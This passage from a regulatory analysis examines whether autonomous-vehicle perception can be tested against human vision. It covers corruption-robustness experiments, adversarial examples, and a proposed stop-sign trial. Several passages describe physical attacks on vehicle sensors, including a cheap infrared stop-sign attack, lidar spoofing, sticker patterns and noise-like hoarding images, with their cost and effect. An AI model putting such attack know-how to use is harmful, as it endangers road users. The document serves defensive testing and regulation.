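Regulators could keep the comparison with a driver but limit the attackers a vehicle has to withstand. Let A be the set of scenes that an attacker with specified money, skill, time and access could produce, including any false signals sent to the sensors. The requirement would then be

H ∩ A ⊆ M

where M is again the set of scenes that the perception system reads correctly. In words, if a careful driver would read the scene correctly and such an attacker could produce it, the system must read it correctly too. For ordinary scenes without an attacker, the regulator could keep full containment or use rate parity.

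Engineers already have ways to describe what an attacker can do. One method in ISO/SAE 21434 rates the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. *ATLAS* (2026), a set of more than 460,000 lidar point clouds for testing detectors, grades attacks by strength. Its weakest attacks add 100 to 200 false points, about as many as early equipment could, and its strongest add 500 to 1,000. A regulator could require a vehicle to pass at one of these levels and its manufacturer to report the results at the next.

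A reasonable limit would probably include the infrared stop sign attack, because Zimmer and colleagues' equipment cost less than $50 and took under a minute to set up. The same limit might exclude the equipment that Sato and colleagues used to track a lidar from 110 metres, which they describe as costly.

One could argue that a limit based on the attacker's spending abandons the human standard, under which only what would fool a driver may fool the vehicle. Infrared light does not fool a driver however much the attacker spends, so human vision cannot justify a limit of $50 or $50,000. A vehicle could also meet the new requirement and still run a stop sign that any driver could read, because the attacker's equipment cost slightly more than the limit.

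The limit is a real concession, but human perception would still determine the right response to each scene, so "stop" would remain correct under infrared light and "drive on" would remain correct in front of a false lidar wall. The limit would determine only which attacks count. The human standard does not settle that question for invisible signals, and if the regulator does not decide it, the manufacturer's engineers will have to do so privately. On balance, the limit replaces a guarantee that is impossible to meet with a human standard that can be tested.

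The idea of the dazzled driver could cover some of the attacks beyond the limit. The vehicle would have to read the sign correctly under attacks within the stated means, and slow down safely whenever it could detect a stronger one. Stronger attacks that leave no detectable trace would remain a risk, and the minister would have to decide whether that risk was low enough to accept.

Officials would need to review the limit often. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigated manipulating lidar with electromagnetic interference, so a list of tests that covered only laser attacks would already be incomplete. Attacks also get cheaper. Zimmer and colleagues report that infrared projectors cost tens of thousands of dollars and that earlier methods using infrared lasers cost thousands. A limit of $1,000, based on the laser method published in 2024, would have left out infrared attacks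 on signs, which someone could carry out for less than $50 by September 2025.

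## Can the limits of human vision be measured and turned into a test?

To apply the containment requirement, with or without a limit on the attacker's means, testers must first work out which scenes belong to H, the set that a careful driver reads correctly. The most complete attempt comes from Hu and colleagues, who based their two requirements on measurements of how well people recognise cars in altered photographs. Their participants sat at computers rather than driving, but a test for vehicles would need much the same steps.

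### Choosing how to alter the pictures

A picture can be spoiled in many ways, so a tester needs some principle for choosing among them. Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards in computer vision. It lists what could go wrong with everything from the light source, the air and the object to the camera and the software. One entry, for example, concerns a fault in the camera's focus, which defocus blur can imitate. The team kept 954 of the 1,470 entries, leaving out software faults, problems between several cameras and anything that changes over time, because altering a single picture cannot reproduce these.

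They then went through 50 ready-made alterations from a software library and an earlier benchmark. Of these, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of the 45 could vary smoothly from slight to severe. Several imitated the same hazard, so the team kept one for each, leaving eight: defocus blur, random noise, frost, brightness, contrast, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

A regulator would find such a checklist useful, because anyone who thinks a hazard is missing can point to the relevant entry. But a method limited to single pictures cannot cover some hazards that matter on a road, such as a flickering lamp or a cyclist who disappears behind a van for a second and reappears.

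### Scoring how much a picture has lost

The settings in image software are a poor guide to how much harder a picture has become to see. Raising the brightness washes out a photograph taken in sunshine but may reveal a car in one taken at dusk. Hu and colleagues therefore score the result and ignore the setting. Their score, visual change or Δv, runs from 0 to 1:

Δv = 0, if the change is invisible to people or improves the picture

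Δv = 1 − VIF, otherwise

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes visual information fidelity (VIF) as the amount of information a person could extract from the altered picture, divided by the amount they could extract from the original. A formula estimates both amounts from the statistics of natural images and a simple model of human vision, so nobody has to look at the picture. In one of the paper's examples, three increasing amounts of frost on the same photograph score 0.005, 0.71 and 0.96.

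A common scale lets a tester compare frost with blur. But the formula estimates lost information, which is not the same as difficulty, so Hu and colleagues still needed people to find out how much loss matters.

### Finding where people begin to fail

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise to stop them from processing the image for longer, and then chose between "car" and "not car". Such a brief view may not represent well how a driver looks at the road. For each of the eight alterations, the team used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs and collected five answers per picture, for a total of 80,000 answers across all eight. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, so participants could not recognise a blurred car from having seen it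 sharp.

The team grouped the altered pictures by Δv, smoothed the results and used a statistical test to find where accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. The range up to that point is the human-tolerated range. They estimated a separate limit for consistency, the point where answers to the altered pictures began to match answers to the originals less well than they had for the slightest alterations.

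| Alteration | Accuracy holds up to Δv of | Answers stay consistent up to Δv of |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Most of these limits are very high. According to the formula, blur could remove 98% of the visual information before people got noticeably worse at recognising cars. This is probably partly because the task requires little detail. A blurred shape with two dark patches underneath may be enough to recognise a car, but it would not be enough to read a speed limit.

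The two limits for contrast are far apart. This can happen if people make as many mistakes as before but on different pictures, though chance may also explain some of the gap.

The limits also depend on the number of answers, because it takes more data to detect a small drop than a large one. Suppose people get 95% of the originals right. With 100 answers in a group, a standard test at the 5% level would detect a drop only once accuracy fell to 90%. With 1,000, it would detect a fall to about 94%. A small experiment therefore tends to produce a wider human-tolerated range, and so a stricter requirement for the machine, even if people's eyesight is the same. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the size of drop that counts, such as two percentage points, and collecting enough answers to detect it.

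### The pass mark

With these limits, Hu and colleagues could put numbers into their two requirements. Correctness-preservation concerns accuracy, *m*:

m(altered pictures with Δv ≤ t) ≥ m(original pictures)

Here t is the limit for accuracy, which is 0.84 for frost. Prediction-preservation concerns *s*, the share of altered pictures to which the model gives the same label as it gave to the original:

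s(altered pictures with Δv ≤ u) ≥ s(barely altered pictures)

The limit u is the consistency limit, which is 0.91 for frost. The comparison is with barely altered pictures because a model always agrees with itself about an unaltered one, which gives a score of 100% that might be impossible to maintain.

The team checked the classifier ResNet50 against the requirements for noise by drawing 200 batches of 50 photographs and adding noise within the human-tolerated range. Accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy copies, a gap of 0.0045. The uncertainty in that gap, estimated from how much results varied between batches, was a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass with 95% confidence, a model needs a gap that is still zero or less after the tester adds 1.645 standard deviations:

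0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

This is above zero, so ResNet50 fails. It also fails on prediction-preservation, where the same sum gives 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085.

None of the 13 models the team tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the rule fails any model for which the tester cannot rule out a small drop. With batches of 50 pictures, that includes some excellent models. A model with no gap at all would score 0 + 0.0100 with the same uncertainty and also fail. Even if ResNet50 had labelled every noisy picture correctly, it would have needed a smaller uncertainty to pass, because its accuracy on the originals left room for an improvement of only 0.0047.

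A regulator could fix this by allowing a tolerance. If the rule permitted a drop of up to 1.5 percentage points, ResNet50 would pass on correctness, since the upper estimate of its drop is 1.45 points. Larger batches would narrow the estimate. But no experiment on human eyesight can determine the right tolerance, because that depends on how much harm missing a car does and how often it is likely to happen.

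A model can also score 99% while missing many cars. Accuracy in this test includes correct "not car" answers, so if one picture in 100 shows a car, a model that never finds any will be right 99% of the time. A test for vehicles would have to report missed objects and false alarms separately.

### Comparing machines with people

A more basic weakness of the requirements is that they compare a model with itself. The human data only determine how severe the alterations may be. A program that answers "car" to every picture satisfies both formulas, because its answers never change and its accuracy is the same on altered pictures as on originals, while a far more useful model whose accuracy drops from 99.5% to 98% does not satisfy both. The requirements are a reasonable measure of stability, but testing whether a machine sees as well as a person requires comparing the two on the same kind of picture.

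Shen and colleagues did this on a larger scale, with 7,718 participants, 14 corruptions and 21 models. People again had 200 milliseconds per picture but now chose among 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals. The team drew a curve of accuracy against Δv for people, h(v), and another for each model, m(v). They then calculated two indices. The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) measures how close the model comes to people where people do better:

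HMRI = 1 − ∫ max(0, h(v) − m(v)) dv ÷ ∫ h(v) dv

The model robustness superiority index (MRSI) measures how far the model is ahead where it does better:

MRSI = ∫ max(0, m(v) − h(v)) dv ÷ ∫ m(v) dv

Both integrals run over Δv from 0 to 1. Suppose people are right 90% of the time at every level of corruption, while a model is right 96% of the time in the lower half of the range and 78% in the upper half. People lead by 12 points in the upper half, so HMRI is 1 − 0.06/0.90, or 0.93. The model leads by 6 points in the lower half, so MRSI is 0.03/0.87, or 0.03.

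The model outperforms people on lightly corrupted pictures, but this does not raise its HMRI. A score of 1 therefore requires it to match the average person at every level of corruption. This requirement is stricter than rate parity, because a model cannot make up for failures in heavy frost by excelling in light frost. It is weaker than containment, because the index averages over many pictures within each level.

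No model reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy on the most common kind of noise, although three reached it for consistency. Those three also beat people on accuracy once Δv passed 0.85, where noise had destroyed most of what people rely on. The gap between models and people was largest for blur.

Shen and colleagues narrowed the gap quickly by further training a standard ResNet50 on about 12,000 pictures with corruptions spread across the full range. Its HMRI for accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.83 on median blur, from 0.52 to 0.69 on frost and from 0.57 to 0.77 on glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. Much of the original weakness therefore came from unfamiliarity with the corruptions. This is encouraging for manufacturers but a problem for regulators, because a manufacturer that knows which corruptions are in the test can train on exactly those.

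The study also suggests a way to run fewer human experiments. People coped about equally well with four types of noise, and about equally well with five types of blur, so a tester could measure people on one type of noise and one type of blur and reuse the results for the others. The tester would still have to try every type on the machine, because most models did better with one type of noise than with another that people found just as easy.

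### Where the gap stands now

Models have improved since then. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that the older tests have become too easy because developers now train models on huge collections of pictures from the web, many of which are already blurred, noisy or badly compressed. It therefore introduces six distortions that rarely occur online. One replaces each small tile of a photograph with a different picture of similar colour, another cuts the photograph into bent vertical strips, and a third covers it with assorted image patches.

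Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 university students. The students sat in a dark laboratory, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and could earn a bonus for doing well. On three of the distortions, the best models roughly matched the best students, though the best students still beat every model on the most severe version of the vertical strips. On the other three, including the image patches, the best models were far ahead. Li and colleagues note that people vastly outperformed models a few years earlier.

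That result differs from Shen and colleagues', even though people had more than ten times as long to look. The two studies used different distortions and different models. Li and colleagues also compared the best model with the best person on each distortion, whereas Shen and colleagues compared many individual models with an average person. A car must process images from several cameras many times a second, so its networks may well be smaller and weaker than the best in either study.

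People have kept their advantage over models longest on blurred pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed existing human answers and compared them with those of several families of models. The models typically beat people on clear or lightly distorted pictures, but people often did better under strong blur. Training can apparently close this gap too. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a training schedule modelled on how human eyesight develops. As blur increased, the resulting network's accuracy fell roughly as people's did, while an ordinary ResNet50's accuracy dropped sharply.

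Results for newer, general-purpose models are mixed. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of 170 clear diagrams perfectly and did just as well under the stronger of two levels of blur. It did worse under JPEG compression, with 153 perfect transcriptions at the moderate level and, surprisingly, 160 at the heavy level, though that difference may be chance. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), by contrast, blur reduced most openly available models to guessing. Neither experiment included people, and the tasks were too different to compare directly.

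The best models now match or beat people on many kinds of degraded photographs when judged on accuracy alone, so matching the human error rate on such pictures looks achievable.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Containment is harder to achieve because it depends on which pictures the machine gets wrong. Researchers measure the overlap between two observers' mistakes with a statistic called error consistency, or κ:

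κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. The expected agreement is what their accuracies would produce if their mistakes were independent. A κ of 1 means they get exactly the same pictures wrong, and 0 means the overlap is no greater than chance. Li and colleagues found values from 0 to 0.4 between models and people.

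Suppose a person and a model each get 90% of a set of altered pictures right. By chance they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). With a κ of 0.4, the top of the range that Li and colleagues found, they agree on 89.2%. Both are then wrong on 4.6% of the pictures and the model alone is wrong on 5.4%, so the model violates containment on that 5.4% even though it satisfies rate parity exactly. More than half of the model's mistakes are on pictures that the person read correctly, and with a κ of 0 that share rises to nine-tenths.

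Some difference between models' mistakes and people's is unavoidable, because people don't make identical mistakes either. Xu and colleagues therefore used the agreement between people as their standard, and found that no model came close to it. High accuracy didn't guarantee humanlike mistakes. Vision transformers, a type of network that often scored higher than older designs, made the least humanlike errors on moderately distorted pictures.

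Xu and colleagues also found that under moderate distortion people tend to fail on the same pictures, so the difficulty seems to come mostly from the picture. Under severe distortion, the mistakes vary more from person to person. So it is reasonable to treat H as a fairly definite set in moderately bad conditions, though its edge becomes vague in very bad ones.

Other kinds of visual task show a similar pattern. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people and several general-purpose models the same searches for a target among other objects. Searches that were hard for people were generally hard for the models, and error rates were strongly correlated (0.82). But people took extra time to make sure that a target was absent, whereas in complex searches the models were strongly biased towards one answer, "present" or "absent", regardless of the picture.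 A perception system with a strong bias towards "absent" would be dangerous even if its overall error rate were humanlike.

#### Testing picture by picture

A regulator who wanted to test containment itself would need to know which individual pictures people can read. Five answers per picture, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, are too few. If only 80% of people can recognise the car in a particular picture, five people chosen at random will all recognise it about a third of the time. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of people can read a picture, a tester needs 59 correct answers and no wrong ones.

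At 59 answers per picture, a test of 1,000 pictures would need 59,000 answers, which is feasible because Hu and colleagues collected 80,000. The tester would discard any picture that somebody misread, including some that nearly everyone can read, and so would need to start with more than 1,000 to have that many left. Every remaining picture that the machine got wrong would violate containment.

Once a manufacturer has seen the test pictures, it can train its system on them, so the tester would have to keep them secret and replace them regularly.

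### From photographs to roads

None of the human experiments above used road scenes as a driver sees them. Hu and colleagues expect their limits to apply to new pictures of the same kind, and they got much the same results from random subsets of their data. But the limits differ greatly between kinds of picture. For JPEG compression, the limit for accuracy was 0.94 on ordinary photographs but only 0.60 on a second collection of tiny, low-resolution pictures. For contrast, the limit for accuracy was 0.77 on the photographs and 0.63 on the second collection, while the limit for consistency was 0.28 on the photographs and 0.86 on the second collection.

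A regulator would therefore have to repeat the experiments with pictures from the relevant cameras and roads. Hu and colleagues suggest that one set of results could apply to road scenes from the same area taken with cameras of similar quality. Under Britain's draft safety principles, data about human drivers should likewise come from comparable locations and circumstances.

Δv is also poorly suited to street scenes because it gives one score to the whole picture, and the part that matters may be very small. A pedestrian 50 metres away fills less than 0.1% of the picture from a typical wide-angle camera. Mist over that spot could hide the pedestrian completely but would hardly change the score. A strong tint over the whole scene might also score highly without hiding anything. A tester could avoid these problems by calculating the score only for the area around each object.

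A further limitation is that VIF, the formula behind Δv, suits changes such as blur, noise and fading. Shen and colleagues point out that it does not cover geometric changes. A sign that a lorry has bent, or one that a driver sees from a sharp angle, therefore falls outside the method. Xu and colleagues avoid the formula by scoring each distortion according to how far it lowers human accuracy:

score = (average on distorted pictures − average on clear pictures) ÷ spread on clear pictures

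The averages and the spread are calculated from people's accuracies, after a transformation that stretches out differences close to 0% and 100%. This method works for any alteration, including a bent sign, and puts dissimilar alterations on one scale of difficulty. But somebody has to show people every type and strength of distortion first, whereas a computer can work out Δv for a new picture on its own. The limits also depend heavily on the task. With 16 categories to choose from, people did significantly worse than normal in 58 of the 65 conditions.

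#### Finding objects as well as naming them

Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method from classifiers to detectors by splitting the task in two. Participants located objects in one experiment and named objects that somebody had already located in another. The performance of a detector splits in the same way:

precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of naming what it has located

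Here precision is roughly the share of the detector's reports that are correct. A detector that meets the human-based requirement for both locating and naming also meets it for the whole task. The reverse may not hold, because a detector can make up for poor locating with good naming.

Scoring locating and naming separately can reveal differences that matter for safety. Two detectors had the same overall score of 0.39 for finding people in everyday photographs. One came closer to meeting the requirement for locating them (0.81 against 0.77, where 1 means fully met), and the other came closer on naming (0.84 against 0.73). A car can brake for something in its path without identifying it, so a manufacturer might prefer the detector that locates better.

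This is the closest any of these studies comes to what a vehicle does. It is still not very close, because the pictures were not taken from the driver's seat, and *Human Experiment*, the project's page about its tests with people, lists only frost and changes in brightness.

#### Bad weather without a human baseline

Research on road scenes, by contrast, tends not to test people. In *FogDrive* (2026), which uses computer-generated driving scenes, a detector trained on clear-weather scenes found 62% of objects on clear days but only 25% in dense fog, while one trained on foggy scenes found 59% in dense fog. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that detection also got worse in rain and was least stable at night.

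These results show a lot about detectors, but not whether any of them meets the human standard, because careful drivers might have missed the same vehicles. Researchers could find out simply by showing people the same scenes.

As an alternative, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) deliberately proposes requirements in absolute terms rather than by comparison with human vision. In its example, a system 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it, in their correct positions, under every listed condition, including faults such as a scratched lens, a camera knocked out of place, dirt and low light. The paper sorts these faults into five groups, which contain 252 combinations in total. If faults from different groups can occur together, the number rises to more than 80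 million, so a tester would have to choose which combinations to test.

A requirement of this kind answers part of the complaint that the human standard is too weak, but somebody still has to decide how much dirt or darkness the system must cope with. Shahbeigi and colleagues would rely on experts and test data for this. They describe a "low" level of scratching as one that the AI can tolerate, which risks setting the limit by what the system can already do.

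Measurements of human vision could supply an independent limit for conditions that affect eyes as well as cameras. A rule might require a vehicle to detect a pedestrian from 50 metres in any fog through which 95% of careful drivers would see them. No such comparison exists for a scratched lens or a misaligned camera, so the regulator would have to set those limits on other grounds.

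## Does a test built on human vision cover a deliberate attacker?

A change too faint for people to see has a visual change score (Δv) of 0, so it lies inside the human-tolerated range, as Hu and colleagues confirm. A machine that errs because of such a change should fail their requirements, so in principle the requirements cover an attacker who slightly alters the pixels of an image. But the test would almost never find the attack, because it randomly picks the settings of ordinary corruptions, such as the amount of frost or noise, while an attacker searches for a change that makes the network fail.

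### Average cases and worst cases

Shen and colleagues describe corruption tests as measuring average-case performance and adversarial tests as measuring worst-case performance. Let f be a network, x a picture with the right label y, and S the set of changes δ that a tester allows. Average-case accuracy is the chance of a right answer when both the picture and the change are random:

average-case accuracy = P(f(x + δ) = y)

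Worst-case accuracy, which researchers usually call robust accuracy, is the share of pictures that the network gets right under every allowed change:

worst-case accuracy = P(f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S)

In an invented example, a network is tested on 100 photographs of stop signs, each with a million possible faint changes. For 60 of the photographs, ten of the million changes make the network misread the sign. For the other 40, none do. The network misreads 600 of the 100 million combinations, so its average-case accuracy is 99.9994%, but its worst-case accuracy is 40%. A tester who tries 1,000 random changes on one of the 60 vulnerable photographs has about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one. An attacker who knows the network's weights may find one in seconds.

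Real networks can show an even larger gap. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs that researchers often use for these tests, stores each picture as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. The usual rule lets an attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible changes to a picture. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinary network that labelled 94.78% of the original pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% under this rule.

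They suggest a geometric reason. The pictures that this network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of cats vary in only 10 to 20. A set that spreads so widely passes close to every other picture, so a small change is enough to make the network label a picture of a dog "cat". Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attacks better, as this explanation predicts.

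Nobody can try 10³⁷⁸⁰ changes, so testers run several strong search programs and count the pictures for which none of them finds a change that fools the system. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because someone may invent a better search.

A faulty test can also make a network look weaker than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a mistake in another team's test of a defence that Fort had helped to invent. The attack program should have kept every pixel value within 8 of the original, but it started each round from the picture it had already altered, so the changes could reach 160 after 20 rounds. As a result, the defence appeared to have almost no robustness. The other team acknowledged the error. When Fort enforced the limit, a stronger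 version of the defence had an accuracy above 20% under attack. A regulator would need someone to look at the attacked pictures as well as the scores.

### Do attacks on machines affect people?

If the same attacks fooled careful drivers, a machine would not violate the containment requirement by being fooled too. The early experiments found that attacks on machines also influence people, but only slightly.

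In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer to each of ten networks to blur pictures roughly as the eye does, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes, 32 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, were large enough to notice.

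People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on clean ones. They also made more mistakes than on pictures with the same alteration added upside down, so the loss of picture quality was probably not the only cause. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on attacked pictures than on clean ones. When neither label was right, as with an aeroplane altered towards "dog", people chose the attacker's label more often than they would have by chance. But people who could look for as long as they liked generally still recognised the object.

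Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had labelled a picture. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people saw abstract patterns that a network had labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Given the machine's label and a random alternative, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. In another experiment, people saw handwritten digits that an attack had altered. When they guessed which wrong digit the machine had read, 89% of them did better than chance. But they could still see the original digit, so the attack had not fooled them.

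*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this agreement means. Its experiments suggest that people made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and labels, agreement between people and networks fell to near chance.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used fainter changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and set no time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given object. For example, they might be asked which version of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat. In one experiment, with a change of 2 steps, people picked the version the attack was designed to promote 52% of the time.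 A network not used to design the attack picked it 85.3% of the time.

The effect on people is statistically reliable, but it is much weaker than being fooled at the wheel. Both versions showed an omelette, so neither choice was a mistake about what was in the picture. A rate of 52% means that the attack gained about two more choices in every 100 than chance would have given it. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people what a single attacked picture showed, the participants made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. A driver approaching a junction similarly has to recognise one sign, not decide which of two stop signs looks slightly more like a speed limit sign. These experiments therefore give little reason to excuse a vehicle that misreads a faintly altered sign.

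### Attacks that fool people as well

The effect on people can be much larger if the attacker designs the changes using a more robust network. Engineers can make a network more robust through adversarial training, in which they attack it during training and correct its answers. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to design changes to photographs of animals. People recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed.

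With the largest change in the main experiment, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had very little effect on people. When the team tried to steer people towards a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

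A likely explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on patterns that people ignore, so an attacker has to alter features that matter to people too. Containment suits this situation well because it allows errors that the network shares with people.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how many of a network's errors people also make. Their best network labelled 73.71% of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 pictures that the network got wrong. Average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46% if people labelled all the other pictures correctly, which implies that the three people got about 64% of the difficult pictures right.

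The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because they no longer showed the original object clearly enough. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. A regulator who required a perfect score on attacked pictures would therefore be requiring a machine to identify the original object even where people see a different one or nothing recognisable. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

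The network still misread 1,902 valid pictures, about a fifth of those that remained, and these errors would count against it under containment. The true number may be lower. The team accepted a picture as valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence, which is a low bar for a scene that careful drivers are supposed to read reliably. The sample of raters was also very small, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so tiny that people find some of them hard even without an attack. The human score also doesn't show how people would cope with an attack designed against them, because the attack program was trying to fool the network.

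Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that larger networks and more training data would raise accuracy on attacked pictures to only about 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance with 2024 methods would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years. Better training methods could change that estimate, but the study's results suggest that 100% would be the wrong target even with unlimited computing power.

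Some informal evidence suggests that people and models make the same errors on other pictures. Fort showed a lecture audience two altered pictures that had fooled a robust model, along with a short list of possible labels. Most people agreed with the model that the altered house was a road and the altered sea was a mountain.

### How close robust networks have come to people

More recent comparisons still find large gaps between people and models. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs that the researchers had covered with geometric patterns. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty, though each level had only 25 pictures. Several models were much less accurate from the easy level onwards, but one that the researchers had trained further on attacked pictures did considerably better.

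*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) compared four of the strongest adversarially trained networks with 60 people. The researchers generated 1,008 pictures that two of the networks confidently labeled differently, and asked people to choose between two categories for each. Each network predicted people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

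The scores may understate how humanlike the four networks are. If the two categories were the two networks' labels, each human choice would agree with one network and contradict the other, so the four would average about 50% however humanlike they were. The scores do show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. The results for 17 additional models are a better indication of the general gap. Those models agreed with people on 67.3% of the pictures, compared with 81.3% agreement between one person and another.

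The standard attack test covers only small changes to existing photographs, so a network can do well on it and still classify other images differently from people. An attacker with a printer or a projector has no reason to keep to small changes.

### Changes that a robust network misses

Adversarial training can also make a network too insensitive, so that it ignores a small change that alters what a picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, in one case turning a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels.

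Tramèr's team tested a network whose designers had proved that, for 87% of a standard set of digits, it would keep giving the right label even if someone changed every pixel by up to 40% of the range from black to white. The team made changes within that limit to try to turn one digit into another, and 40 people labelled the results. The network agreed with people on 63% of the examples made by a program, but on only 12% of those a team member made by hand.

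The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep labelling the image "3" even when the digit had become a 5. Other networks with strong defences against small changes also matched human labels on these examples less often than an undefended network did.

The same problem could affect a road test. Suppose a road crew raises a speed limit from 30 to 50 by pasting a new digit over the old one. The new digit covers a tiny part of the scene, so Δv may be close to 0, and careful drivers will read "50". Under containment, the vehicle must also read "50". But a test that only checks whether the vehicle's reading stays the same would pass a vehicle that still read "30" and fail one that read the new sign correctly.

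A better formula than Δv would not fully solve this. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance measure that always matches human judgements of meaning is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people. A regulator can use a formula to choose which altered signs to test, but still needs people to look at them.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made much larger changes, until the photographs looked like coloured noise. The attacked network kept the original label with almost complete confidence, while a second network recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 pictures. A pilot with five people also found a large gap between their recognition of the pictures and the attacked network's. Adversarial training did not prevent the attack.

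Someone might put a pattern like this on a roadside hoarding, so that drivers saw coloured noise and a vehicle detected a stop sign. The vehicle would violate containment, because a driver would see that there was no sign. Software that looks for low confidence would not help, since it flagged none of the altered pictures in Borji's tests. But the attack depended heavily on the particular network. On larger photographs, a second network kept the original label at most 10% of the time, so an attacker would probably need detailed knowledge of the vehicle's software.

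### A trial for one altered stop sign

A regulator could avoid many of these problems by testing one physical attack on drivers and vehicles in the same setting. The following design and its numbers are illustrative.

The regulator puts a sticker pattern on a real stop sign and records 600 approaches, varying the speed, the light and the position in the lane. The vehicle's sensors record each approach, while a separate camera films it from the driver's position. This camera should capture only what human eyes can see, because drivers who watched footage from an infrared-sensitive camera might see a pattern that would be invisible to them on the road.

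Each licensed driver watches a series of videos of ordinary junctions that includes one approach to the altered sign, and presses a brake pedal when they would start to slow down. They then say what the sign required. No driver sees the altered sign twice, because the first viewing would prepare them for the second. Another group watches approaches to the unaltered sign, to check whether poor video quality is causing errors.

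Before the trial starts, the regulator publishes the pass rule, the definition of an error and the grounds for excluding a participant. Exclusions can change the results a lot. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) asked 400 people to identify ambiguous digits and excluded 154 of them based on check questions. If a manufacturer could choose the exclusions after seeing the answers, it could make drivers look worse and its vehicle look better by comparison.

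A final question could be whether drivers noticed anything unusual about the sign. Noticing an alteration is different from misreading the sign. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged only whether pictures looked altered. Drivers' answers would help the regulator decide whether to treat the attack as invisible.

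#### Can drivers read the sign?

The regulator first has to establish that careful drivers read the altered sign correctly. Suppose 300 drivers watch it and none of them misreads it. The calculation used earlier for a car's repeated passes gives the highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The regulator can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such drivers would misread the sign. One error among the 300 would raise this bound to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to about 2.1%.

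#### Does the vehicle do as well?

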